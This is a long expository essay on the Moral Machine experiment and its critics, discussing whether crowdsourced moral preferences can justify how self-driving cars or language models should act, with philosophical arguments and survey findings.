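Some of the variation follows national conditions. Respondents from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the website measures something real, even though its visitors were self-selected. That inference is fair, but the correlations also make the averages harder to use as a standard. If people favour executives because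 they have grown used to inequality, a car that followed their preferences would extend that inequality to whom it spares in a crash. The researchers leave the cause open and note that egalitarian norms might instead shape both a country's economy and its people's answers.

### What the average leaves out

Like the simulator's coefficients, an average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not show how much worse people think one outcome is than another, so it cannot settle cases in which harm is uncertain. On the day the Moral Machine results came out in 2018, an article in The Conversation pointed out that the choice between an infant and an elderly passenger might be almost a toss-up for some people and easy for others. Both groups would click on the same picture, so the survey would not record the difference.

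The article describes a car that must choose between a 10 per cent chance of killing a child and a 50 per cent chance of killing a pensioner. Suppose Ann thinks the child's death would be 1.2 times as bad as the pensioner's, and Ben thinks it would be 20 times as bad. On the Moral Machine, both always spare the child. If they multiply each harm by its probability, Ann compares 0.12 for the child with 0.5 for the pensioner and lets the car put the child at risk, while Ben compares 2 with 0.5 and protects the child. The decision changes at a ratio of five. A million people like Ann would produce the same average marginal component effect (AMCE) as a million like Ben, so more data of the same kind would not reveal whether the public's ratio is above or below five.

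In the dilemmas used by Awad and colleagues, the car knows for certain who is in the road and who will die. They call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. A later article, *Crowdsourcing moral machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), describes a "statistical trolley problem" in which conventional cars kill 100 people and either of two programs for self-driving cars would cut the deaths to 20. Under one program, 15 passengers and five cyclists die, and under the other, one passenger and 19 cyclists die. The researchers concede that data on all-or-nothing crashes are not enough to decide which program is better, but they consider such data a useful starting point.

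### What the researchers wanted the data for

The Moral Machine's designers have repeatedly denied proposing that cars should obey a poll, although critics often read the project that way. In the 2018 paper, they describe the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers do not endorse them in the end. In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts should regulate these trade-offs and that nobody should settle them by referendum. They want the experts to know what citizens think, partly so that public preferences can break a tie when experts disagree.

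In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article for the magazine Behavioral Scientist, Awad argues that survey answers may inform the people who write the rules but should not go directly into policy or a car's software. Awad cites the German ethics commission as an example of experts whom such answers could have helped. The commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and an engineer would struggle to follow both instructions.

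The 2018 paper presents the website as a way to start a conversation that would lead to a collective decision about machine ethics. It describes machine ethics as a chance to decide "as a community" what is right and then to ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Read on its own, that sentence could be mistaken for a plan to put the survey results into cars, but it calls for a collective decision. Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote the paper, later explained that the purpose was never to establish by polling what ought to be done all things considered, as Paulo and colleagues report.

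The researchers' main reason for consulting the public is still that citizens may reject cars whose ethics they dislike. *The Moral Psychology of AI*, a chapter by members of the team, extends this practical argument to other machines. The argument is a version of claim 4, which is much weaker than the claim that the averages identify the right action.

Sütfeld and colleagues had asked for decisions made in the driver's seat. In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues wanted people's judgments of what is best instead. They consider a driver's split-second reaction irrelevant, since engineers can program a car to do what people think best "from the comfort of an armchair". A quick click on a website may not capture that judgment, however.

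### Training and testing language models on the crowd

People now bring moral questions to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Delphi, a research system released in 2021, was an early and direct application of the idea of an average moral answer to these models. Its developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.75 million human moral judgements. Most of the judgements came from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Delphi therefore learned to predict how those workers would judge an action.

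Researchers now more often use crowd judgements to test models that are already trained. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing systems. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that start from moral theories, such as utilitarianism, from those that start from what people say. Several of the second kind draw on a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others decide who was in the wrong.

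Forum commenters, unlike Moral Machine visitors, can read one another's comments. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 of the forum's disputes. They then ran an experiment in which 2,159 people judged two disputes each, saw how the forum's users had split or some other information, and judged again. Among people shown only the percentage split, with no arguments, 15.9 per cent of judgements weakened, meaning that the person changed sides or became less confident. The figure was 5.3 per cent in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. A forum's 80 per cent majority may therefore contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Moral Machine visitors saw how they compared with others only after 13 dilemmas, and the results from first sessions alone were much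 the same as the overall results.

A typical way to score a model against the public appears in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025). If 100 people have judged a dilemma, the researchers put it to the model 100 times. The score is the difference between the two shares of "acceptable" answers:

Δ = |P(acceptable, humans) − P(acceptable, model)|

Suppose that 70 of the 100 people find an action acceptable. A model that always calls it acceptable is off by 0.30, and a model that never does is off by 0.70. To get a perfect score, the model has to call the action acceptable 70 times out of 100.

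This is a sensible test of whether a model reflects the range of human opinion, but it is an odd standard for a car, because a car that always did what the majority wanted would score worse than one that chose at random in proportion to people's answers. "Aligned with human preferences" can thus mean reproducing people's disagreement or following the majority, and a machine that has to act cannot do both. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that large models tend to turn graded human preferences into almost absolute ones. A benchmark of this kind counts that as an error, but a designer who wanted cars to follow the majority might not.

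### Closer to the Moral Machine

The largest test of this kind uses the Moral Machine itself. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 crash dilemmas to each of 75 language model versions, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. He calculated nine AMCEs for each version, as Awad and colleagues had for people, and then measured the straight-line distance, in nine dimensions, between each version's set and the human set. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) had already applied the same measure to earlier models.

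Larger models came closer to the human averages, by about 21 per cent on average for each tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially among smaller models. Takemoto describes this as the emergence of more reliable moral judgement.

That description assumes that a judgement is good if it is close to the averages. A single distance also hides which preferences a model gets wrong. Suppose a model matches people on eight dimensions but has no preference between humans and pets. Its distance from the human averages is 0.58. Another model also matches on eight but always spares the young, and its distance is 0.51. The scores are similar, but the first model is as likely to save a dog as a child. A simpler explanation for why large models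 do well may be that larger models have memorised more of what people have written about the Moral Machine's results, which have been public since 2018.

Larger or more capable models do not have moral views closer to people's on every test. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as harm, fairness and loyalty. He compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample and found that more capable models differed more from the sample. Kirgis and Takemoto used different questions, people and measures of a model's power, so both can be right.

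### What a high score shows

A high score is evidence that a model can predict how a certain group of people answered certain questions. Such a model could help someone predict how the public will react to a proposed rule, but only if its success carries over to new cases, which it may not. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas by changing one morally relevant detail. For instance, a person who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models and compared them with 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas.

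People changed their answers most when the victim became someone close to them. The share who chose to break the rule rose by about 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points when the new wording spelled out the benefits of breaking it. Most models changed their answers most when the benefits were spelled out. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether its answers would shift in the same cases as theirs. One older model, OpenHermes 2.5, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas but followed their shifts better than most models when the wording became more emotional. The human sample is small, and with 20 dilemmas a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so the ranking of individual models means little. There is stronger support for the conclusion that a model can match people's answers on a fixed benchmark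 without responding to the considerations that moved them.

In *Position* (August 2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues argue that this weakness goes deeper than poor sampling. They distinguish two problems. The moral value problem is to predict how a population's judgements on a question will be distributed. The moral norm problem is to reach a judgement from the principles of a moral theory, with a justification that actually follows from them. Comparing models with survey answers addresses only the value problem. It belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, rather than normative ethics, the study of which principles are correct and what they require.

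A model can solve either problem without solving the other. Suppose 80 per cent of people would let a car kill one person to save five. A model that approves of this in 80 per cent of its answers solves the value problem perfectly, even if it can't give a reason. Another model might reject the act every time, after showing that it breaks a rule against using people as a mere means. That model would be off by 0.80 on the benchmark, even if its argument were flawless.

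Kierans and colleagues also criticise tests that don't measure what they are supposed to measure. One benchmark from 2025 defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but scores models using moral foundations theory. That theory describes what people care about but does not determine what follows from those concerns. A utilitarian and a Kantian may care equally about harm and still disagree about whether a self-driving car should kill one person to save five.

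Five of the nine benchmarks that Kierans and colleagues compare in detail assess reasoning from moral theories, so their complaint that researchers neglect normative ethics needs some qualification. But no shared dataset sets out what each theory requires in which circumstances, so every team writes its own version of utilitarianism, and nobody can compare the results. Kierans and colleagues propose that experts in the various traditions build one. Researchers could use it to check whether a model applies a theory correctly, but a car's designer would still have to decide which theory the car should follow.

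## Whether what people choose can show what a machine ought to do

A value-of-life scale describes what people chose, so using one to decide what a car will do requires an argument. Sütfeld and colleagues offered one in their 2017 simulator paper, the philosopher Geoff Keeling criticised it that December, and they replied the following June. The exchange is a few pages long and shows what such an argument needs.

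### The argument from context

In outline, the 2017 argument runs like this:

1. People's moral intuitions and choices vary with context.
2. There is therefore "no ground truth in our ethical intuitions that holds irrespective of context".
3. A decision-making system for a particular context should therefore rest on decisions that people make in that context.
4. In unavoidable collisions, a simple value-of-life model describes those decisions well.
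5. Such models are therefore a viable solution for self-driving cars.

The evidence for step 1 is good. Sütfeld and colleagues cite one experiment in which about 10 per cent of people who read the footbridge case endorsed pushing the stranger, but participants in virtual reality pushed him in up to 70 per cent of trials. In another, people made more utilitarian choices after the experimenters put them in a good mood.

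Step 2 could be a claim about psychology, that people's intuitions follow no single pattern across all contexts, or a claim about ethics, that no moral truth holds across all contexts. The wording of the 2017 paper suggests the psychological claim, since it mentions intuitions. But Pipa (2017), a co-author of the study, described it in the conference abstracts *ECEM 2017* without using that word, and wrote that earlier research shows "there is no ground truth for ethical decisions".

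### Keeling's two objections

Keeling interprets step 2 as a claim about ethics that amounts to a commitment to particularism. Particularism holds that no set of moral principles determines the right thing to do in every situation, so what is right has to be worked out case by case. Generalism holds that some set of principles does. A utilitarian, for example, is a generalist because she thinks a single principle determines what is right in every situation.

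His first objection is that variation in people's intuitions does not establish particularism. He says philosophers have given little attention to how psychological data bear on such questions, so Sütfeld and colleagues need to explain why the inference is plausible.

A generalist expects verdicts to vary whenever the facts do. A utilitarian, for example, wants most drivers to keep to the speed limit and an ambulance driver to break it. The objection is stronger when verdicts vary although the facts stay the same, because error is then a more natural explanation than particularism. The same people are at risk on the footbridge whether a participant reads about them or sees them through a headset. Variation in these verdicts doesn't show that there is no correct one, just as disagreement between thermometers doesn't show that a bath has no temperature.

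In the second objection, Keeling grants particularism for the sake of argument and considers two ways Sütfeld and colleagues might get from human choices to a rule for cars. First, they might infer how cars ought to allocate harm directly from how people allocate it. That inference is invalid, because a statement about what is the case does not by itself entail anything about what ought to be. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume. Second, they might hold that human snap judgements determine what is right in a collision. The argument would then be valid, but they would have to explain why anyone should believe that premise.

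Keeling doubts that people's choices can show what a machine ought to do, since designers, unlike drivers, have time to think and should be able to make better decisions. He suggests starting from "one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism". Contractualists judge rules by whether people could agree to them under fair conditions. He compares this to programming decisions that have no moral side, where an engineer would start from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, rather than from a record of what people do. He thinks the same holds for a car that will go on learning, since it still needs initial principles.

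Particularism would not have helped the simulator study much anyway. If every case has to be judged on its own details, the person judging has to notice them, which is hard to do in four seconds, let alone one.

### What the simulator's authors replied

In their reply, Sütfeld and colleagues say that they were writing about behaviour and intuitions and take no side between particularism and generalism. On either view, they argue, anyone who wants to learn people's intuitions in a crash should ask them in conditions like those of a crash. That seems right as advice about experiments. But in their 2017 paper they had written that any decision-making system for a context "should be based on human decisions made in the same context", which is advice about cars. They answer the first objection by giving up the claim Keeling had disputed.

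They also deny wanting cars to copy human behaviour unreflectively, since designers can override the fitted numbers with higher-level rules. They add that some graded, probabilistic model of this kind looks unavoidable, because real situations are rarely textbook examples and a list of fixed categories would miss combinations, draw arbitrary lines or grow too large for anyone to understand. This supports a certain form of model but not any particular source for its numbers, since a utilitarian could fill in the same equation.

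Keeling advises using a good theory. They answer that people don't agree on which theory is right, and that he himself names two competitors. They also find utilitarianism unsuitable because it would require sacrificing innocent bystanders to reduce total harm, and might direct a car towards the cyclist who wears a helmet, since she is better protected. It also provides no unit for measuring harm.

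Experts disagree even about the original trolley case, as *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes. Utilitarians require the bystander to divert the trolley, some philosophers who put duties before outcomes forbid it, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give each of the six people an even chance of surviving. But disagreement among experts does not make a survey correct, and the public also disagrees, as the Osnabrück participants did about driving into the chasm.

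Sütfeld and colleagues list four uses for data on people's choices. The data can help in choosing between moral theories that conflict. They can supply initial numbers once a higher-level rule has set the direction. They can draw attention to things people care about but moral theories leave out, such as animals. And they can show a conflict between a theory and a society's intuitions, which may be a reason to re-examine part of the theory.

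This is a much more modest programme than the 2017 argument, and a better one, but it does not entirely avoid the is–ought gap. Under the rule that allows a "very slight" risk to a person for a dog's sake, the average respondent might put the limit at 1 in 200. If the designers adopt that figure instead of 1 in 2,000, they expose people to ten times as much danger. The survey shows only that respondents said 1 in 200. To justify using the figure, the designers have to add that respondents are likely to be right, are entitled to decide, or would reject a car with a different limit. They could instead say that any figure in the range would do, but then they could equally have picked one themselves.

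Delphi, a language model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements, raises a similar problem. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced it, presents the model as descriptive. On this account, Delphi reports that people think abandoning babies is bad, and leaves open whether it is bad. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model which issues moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. It also points out that conflicting judgements are to be expected in a description of what people believe, but that a moral guide with the same conflicts would contradict itself. Delphi could at least put "most people think" in front of every answer, but a car can't qualify its choice this way because it must either swerve or not.

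### One second, four seconds and three minutes

Sütfeld and colleagues' answer to Keeling's point about pressure is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper it defends. They say that participants gave "qualitatively similar results" with 1 second to decide and with 4. Choices made with 4 seconds were also surprisingly consistent, which they take as a sign that critical thinking had not broken down. But in 2017 they had found the two conditions different enough to need separate sets of coefficients (p = 0.037). They had concluded that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly" and that an algorithm could be largely preferable when time is very short.

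Both statements can be true if haste makes people press the wrong key but doesn't change their judgement. But the researchers had said in 2017 that they could not tell from their data whether this was the whole explanation. One of the differences is also hard to explain as pressing the wrong key, because participants were reluctant to leave their starting lane when they had 4 seconds but not when they had 1.

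Keeling was comparing a driver's few seconds with a designer's months, so a comparison of 1 second with 4 does little to answer his objection. The reply leaves open what longer periods might do. The later finding that people answered much the same with 4 seconds as with no limit gives the reply some support. But the 2017 paper's review of earlier research includes two results that support Keeling. In one study, people made to deliberate for three minutes gave more utilitarian answers to hard cases such as the footbridge than people who had to answer within 8 seconds. In another, a persuasive argument could change people's moral judgements, but only if they had extra time to think about it. Removing a deadline may therefore make little difference unless people also have something to think about.

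The 2017 paper also uses human choices in two conflicting ways, as the standard a car should meet and, when the choices are hurried, as mistakes it should avoid. To call a hurried choice a mistake, the researchers need another standard, and the obvious candidate is what the same people would choose with more time. But if slower choices can correct faster ones, there is no clear reason to stop at 4 seconds.

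### Three premises that might close the gap

The argument from "most people choose this" to "the car should do this" needs a premise connecting the two to be valid. Relativism, response-dependence and the view that intuitions are evidence could each supply one. A hard case for comparing them is an imaginary country where 80 per cent of people want a car to hit a member of an ethnic minority rather than a member of the majority.

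The example is realistic. The Moral Machine did not include ethnicity, but Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller trolley studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. Savulescu and colleagues think policymakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

Paulo and colleagues follow the philosopher Thomas Pölzler in defining relativism as the view that whether a moral judgement is true depends on the beliefs, traditions, practices or sentiments of individuals or groups. They suggest that relativism would make it easier to give public preferences some moral weight, and that it may be more convincing than the universalist view that one true morality applies to everyone.

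If the relevant beliefs are those of the country's majority, the racist rule is right in that country, and the minority are mistaken to object. A relativist can avoid this by making truth relative to smaller groups, but then the rule is right relative to the majority and wrong relative to the minority, and an engineer who must write one program still doesn't know what to do. The relativist might instead appeal to the society's deeper commitments, such as a constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The rule could well be wrong by that standard, but a survey about crashes does not measure deeper commitments. So relativism could be true without supporting the use of the survey.

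A property is **response-dependent** if having it is a matter of how certain observers would respond under certain conditions. Colour is the usual example. On one account, to be red is to look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Similarly, an action might be right because certain people would approve of it under certain conditions. Unlike relativism, this view can give a single answer for everybody. It also allows today's majority to be wrong, just as a crowd under a yellow street lamp can be wrong about the colour of a coat.

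Whether the view endorses the racist rule depends on the conditions the theorist sets. If clicking on a website is enough, the 80 per cent make the rule right. If the observers must know all the relevant facts, those who hold the preference because of false beliefs about the minority would presumably drop it, but someone who simply cares less about the minority could know every fact and keep it. Requiring the observers to be impartial excludes the rule, but that is a moral requirement the theorist has added, not one drawn from a survey. Ideal observer theory, which judges actions by the reactions of an informed and impartial spectator, includes this requirement. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) draws on the theory in a proposal for allocating kidneys that aims to correct people's judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias.

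The better the conditions for judging, the less they resemble those in which researchers collected the data, so a supporter of the survey would have to show that people would give the same answers if they were ideal observers.

**Intuitions as evidence.** Savulescu and colleagues hold that an intuition can justify a moral view, but that further information can remove this justification, for example by showing that the intuition comes from prejudice or bias. It counts in an intuition's favour if many people in different cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased.

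Suppose someone thinks a proposed rule is as likely to be right as wrong. She also believes that a large majority would support it 9 times in 10 if it were right, but only 3 times in 10 if it were wrong. When she learns that a large majority does support it, her confidence should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. With the racist rule, prejudice would produce a large majority whether or not the rule was right. If the chance of a large majority is 9 in 10 either way, the survey should not change her confidence. Most people would also start with far less than 50 per cent confidence in that rule.

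The same reasoning applies to a less extreme case from Paulo and colleagues. If 70 per cent of a population is elderly and the population votes to spare the elderly, self-interest is enough to explain the result.

This third premise handles the test best, but a person can discount a preference as prejudice only if they already believe that ethnicity should not affect whose life a car protects. In a society where nearly everyone shares the prejudice, few people would discount it. Savulescu and colleagues note that views about the inferiority of women and the treatment of heretics were once almost universal, and that future generations may judge the preference for humans over animals, the strongest in the Moral Machine data, as people today judge those views. Designers need to weigh this sort of evidence against other moral beliefs and arguments, so they cannot derive a rule from a survey alone.

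Two of the four uses of intuitions in the 2018 reply, choosing between theories and re-examining them, already treat intuitions as evidence. Sütfeld and colleagues do not describe their position that way, but it seems the most defensible reading of what they want.

### The evidence for moral theories

Keeling's alternative was to rely on good moral theories, but philosophers decide which theories are good partly by checking them against intuitions about cases. Keeling does this himself in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), where he discusses the claim that a car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, he argues, a surgeon would have to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people find this intuitively wrong, although they think the trolley driver may turn towards one worker to save five. Keeling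 infers that something besides the amount of harm must matter, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die.

Keeling then applies the argument to a self-driving car. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. It can instead accelerate into him, which would kill him but deflect the skid. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would demand too much. A theory that counts only harm implies that the car must accelerate.

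This comes close to the first use that Sütfeld and colleagues listed for their data. It doesn't contradict Keeling's earlier commentary, since he compares intuitions across cases and draws a principle from the contrast, whereas the simulator's drivers had seconds to react. But if "most people have the intuition" counts against a theory, it matters whether they do, and a survey is a good way to find out. Sütfeld and colleagues also rely on intuitions when they call it a shortcoming that utilitarianism would sacrifice bystanders, since a committed utilitarian would not accept that description.

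Savulescu and colleagues argue that if theories rest on the intuitions of a handful of moral philosophers, whose lives and psychology may be unusual, ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophical training does not clearly make intuitions more reliable, either. Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of the wording and order of scenarios on people's moral judgements.

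The philosopher Peter Singer accepts that moral theories are usually tested against intuitions but thinks they should not be. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that many common intuitions are left over from evolution. People favour their children over strangers because genes for doing so spread. Their sense of fairness may have grown out of exchanges like those of monkeys, which pick parasites off one another and turn on any monkey that doesn't return the favour. People also keep their intuitions after their reasons have failed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most said at once that it was wrong. When the story had ruled out each reason they gave, many said they just knew it was wrong.

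Singer applies the same reasoning to the trolley cases. He favours the psychologist Joshua Greene's account, on which the thought of pushing a stranger provokes an emotional alarm that the thought of throwing a switch does not. Singer (2007), *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions?*, adds that whether a way of harming people is ancient or new makes no ethical difference. He argues that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, however it comes about. If so, the intuition about the footbridge is no objection to utilitarianism. The philosopher Folke Tersman explains in *Fresh Air?* that Singer objects to the whole practice of criticising a theory because it conflicts with common intuitions.

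One reply to Singer is that brain scans may show that a reaction is emotional, but they can't show that the feature which triggered it is morally irrelevant. Calling the feature irrelevant is a moral judgement, and so is the claim that five deaths are worse than one. Singer's defenders can say that the claim about deaths is more reasoned and owes less to evolution, but they are then sorting good intuitions from bad rather than doing without intuitions.

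The argument from evolution may also discredit too many intuitions. If an evolved origin discredits the preference for kin, it also discredits the sense of fairness, which few critics of intuition want to give up.

The psychology is disputed as well. People pushed the stranger far more in virtual reality, though one might expect them to push less if pushing feels worse because it is vivid and physical. The 2017 paper describes Cushman's rival theory, in which one mental system evaluates actions, another evaluates outcomes, and both involve emotion. Seeing the victims may turn people's attention to outcomes.

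These replies leave Singer with a good case for being suspicious of moral intuitions, but a weaker one for rejecting them all. The intuition he most wants to discredit is the recoil from violence at close quarters. Visitors to the Moral Machine website click on a picture, which is more like throwing the switch than pushing someone. Greene's findings therefore give little reason to distrust their preference for saving more people. Singer's general argument applies more strongly to preferences that evolution or custom would have produced whether or not they were justified, and the preference for saving people of high status is an obvious candidate.

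### Dilemmas as test questions

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that researchers who use dilemmas as tests with correct answers misunderstand what thought experiments are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley in a paper about abortion to examine why causing a foreseen death can seem permissible in one case but not in another. The example was useful because few readers have prior opinions about trolleys. On LaCroix's account, such a case can show what explains certain intuitions if you have them, but not that diverting the trolley is right. He says a dilemma has no right answer "by design", so scoring a machine on its answers is a category mistake.

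LaCroix names Sütfeld and colleagues among those who draw an "ought" from an "is". He also considers the objection that there are no objective moral facts, so average opinion is the closest thing to a measure of ethical behaviour. He grants the point but considers it irrelevant, because researchers often believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. He worries that companies could call a car "ethical" because its behaviour matches survey results.

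Keeling's 2019 paper predates LaCroix's and answers other critics of trolley cases, but it contains the best available answer to him. Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, yet the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real ones. In the same way, a simplified case can show that some feature of an action affects whether it is permissible, and that feature may also be present in a real collision. Real cars face risks instead of certain deaths, but calculating an expected value still requires deciding which outcomes are good or bad and why, and trolley cases help with that decision.

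On this view a dilemma can have a right answer even if it is hard to find, so LaCroix's claim that it has none "by design" seems too strong. Many of the Moral Machine's questions are not especially hard. It would be wrong for a car to kill five people to spare one cat, and most philosophers would say so without first settling on a complete theory.

LaCroix's objection to scoring still holds, however. Keeling contrasts pairs of cases to find out which features matter, and a principle then has to explain the contrast. A benchmark rewards agreement without requiring an explanation. A machine would get the same credit for matching the public's preference for saving executives over homeless people as for matching the public's preference for saving five people over one.

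### "The Immoral Machine"

The harshest attack on the Moral Machine came from the philosopher John Harris, whose paper *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attributes a four-step argument to the experiment's designers. First, they find out what the public prefers. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that citizens' agreement gives the preferences a moral licence. Fourth, they take this licence to permit cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle. Harris thinks the experiment fails at every step.

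The later steps are a version of claim 1 or claim 3, and Awad and colleagues have denied holding either. Harris's reconstruction is therefore unfair as an account of what the designers proposed, but it works better as a warning to anyone who would program a car to follow the averages directly.

One of Harris's reasons is legal. As Paulo and colleagues recount, he cites the English case of two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy in 1884 and faced a murder charge even though they had acted to survive. He also cites the case of conjoined twins whom doctors separated in 2000, knowing that the weaker twin would die. The doctors operated only after a long and careful court process. Harris concludes that nobody may use collected preferences to decide in advance which innocent people a machine will kill.

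Paulo and colleagues reply that a democracy can change its laws, within constitutional limits, and may consult the public when it does. A preference is not immoral just because it conflicts with the law, since the law may be what needs changing. Legal systems also differ. German lawyers discuss a drowning sailor who pushes another man off a plank that can hold only one of them. His act is illegal but goes unpunished, because the law can't reasonably require him to sacrifice himself. Above all, the sailors were in an emergency, whereas regulators are writing rules for accidents they can foresee.

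That last difference is important, but it supports Harris as well as Paulo and colleagues. The sailor on the plank escapes punishment because his own life is at stake. An engineer is in no danger, so the excuse doesn't extend to her. Some public authority would have to permit what she programs, and Harris is right that a survey is no substitute for that permission.

His other main reason is that majorities can be wrong. He compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. The comparison is a good objection to the view that popularity makes a rule right, but a weaker one to the view that opinions are evidence of what is right. We can measure the Earth's shape without relying on anyone's opinion, but we have no such measurement in ethics, so philosophers who reject the public's judgement have to rely on their own. Paulo and colleagues make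 the related point that neither majorities nor moral philosophers are guaranteed to be right.

Harris also objects that the answers are unconsidered preferences, "given instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game". This is partly a factual claim, and Savulescu and colleagues offer some evidence against it. Visitors who read descriptions of the crashes chose much as those who saw only pictures did, which Savulescu and colleagues take as a sign that the answers are robust and close enough to considered judgements. But people can give the same hasty answer to a sentence and to a drawing, so the agreement shows only that the format made little difference.

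## How answers change with the options, the viewpoint and the day

Visitors to the Moral Machine had only two options, whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. A visitor who thought a car should ignore people's sex could not say so. She had to spare either the man or the woman, and her choice counted in the analysis as favouring one of them. Bigman and Gray set out to measure how far this restriction had shaped the results.

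### A third option

Participants in the first study came from the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. The 2,352 who passed the attention checks answered general questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature such as age or sex. Of these, 1,129 were randomly assigned to choose between two options, for example to kill men and save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. With only two options, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it.

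Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so both figures should hold for the same population. This means that only about 2 per cent of people want cars to favour one sex when they can choose for the car to ignore sex, and that nearly everyone who picks women from two options would change their answer if given that third option. They wouldn't be contradicting themselves, because a person can think that a car should ignore sex and still have a view about which sex it should favour if it had to favour one.

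The 87.7 per cent is also far above the Moral Machine's figure of about 56 per cent. Visitors to the Moral Machine website could decide based on who was crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve. In Bigman and Gray's question, only sex differs, so even a slight preference is enough to decide the answer. A slight preference that nearly everyone shares can therefore look strong or weak, depending on what else is in the question.

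Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except one. When the two groups differed in size, most people still wanted to save the larger one.

People might have liked the third option only because it alone didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel. Under the new wording, the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option when the potential victims differed in sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) or social status (84.7 per cent). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

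In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered features such as age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9 per cent chose the first car. But they had to accept or reject the second car's preferences together, so someone who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled at sparing executives would have had to reject it. The result is therefore good evidence against programming in all the Moral Machine's preferences at once, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

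Bigman and Gray also imagine visitors being forced to choose between black and white pedestrians. The visitors' combined answers might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean they wanted cars on the road to act on it.

### The sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who designed the Moral Machine, replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Reply to*, they accept that the method of measurement can affect the result, but they deny that the website gave egalitarians no way to express their view. Every dilemma involved at least two features, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by another feature. If millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero. This is true, but it is a lot to expect visitors to devise such a policy unprompted and stick to it through 13 crashes.

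Awad and colleagues' second point is that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's original question used the word "kill" and the third did not. The third option, "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", has only pleasant associations. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy just as accurately, but that fewer people would choose it. They place the second study's wording somewhere between the two, and point out that it had already lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, compared with the first study.

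They also had their own evidence, from a part of the website whose data they had not published before. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who thought age should not matter could set it in the middle. The reply reports where 585,531 people left their sliders.

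Four strong preferences from the dilemmas reappeared on the slider: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. In each case the answers leaned clearly to one side, and the middle position, which meant treating both sides alike, was not the most common. It was the most common for four weak preferences, including the one for women. The results differed only for social status, where visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but most often chose to treat high and low status alike on the slider. Awad and colleagues think that the dilemmas may have picked up an implicit bias, and that the same people would probably be unhappy to see a car act on it.

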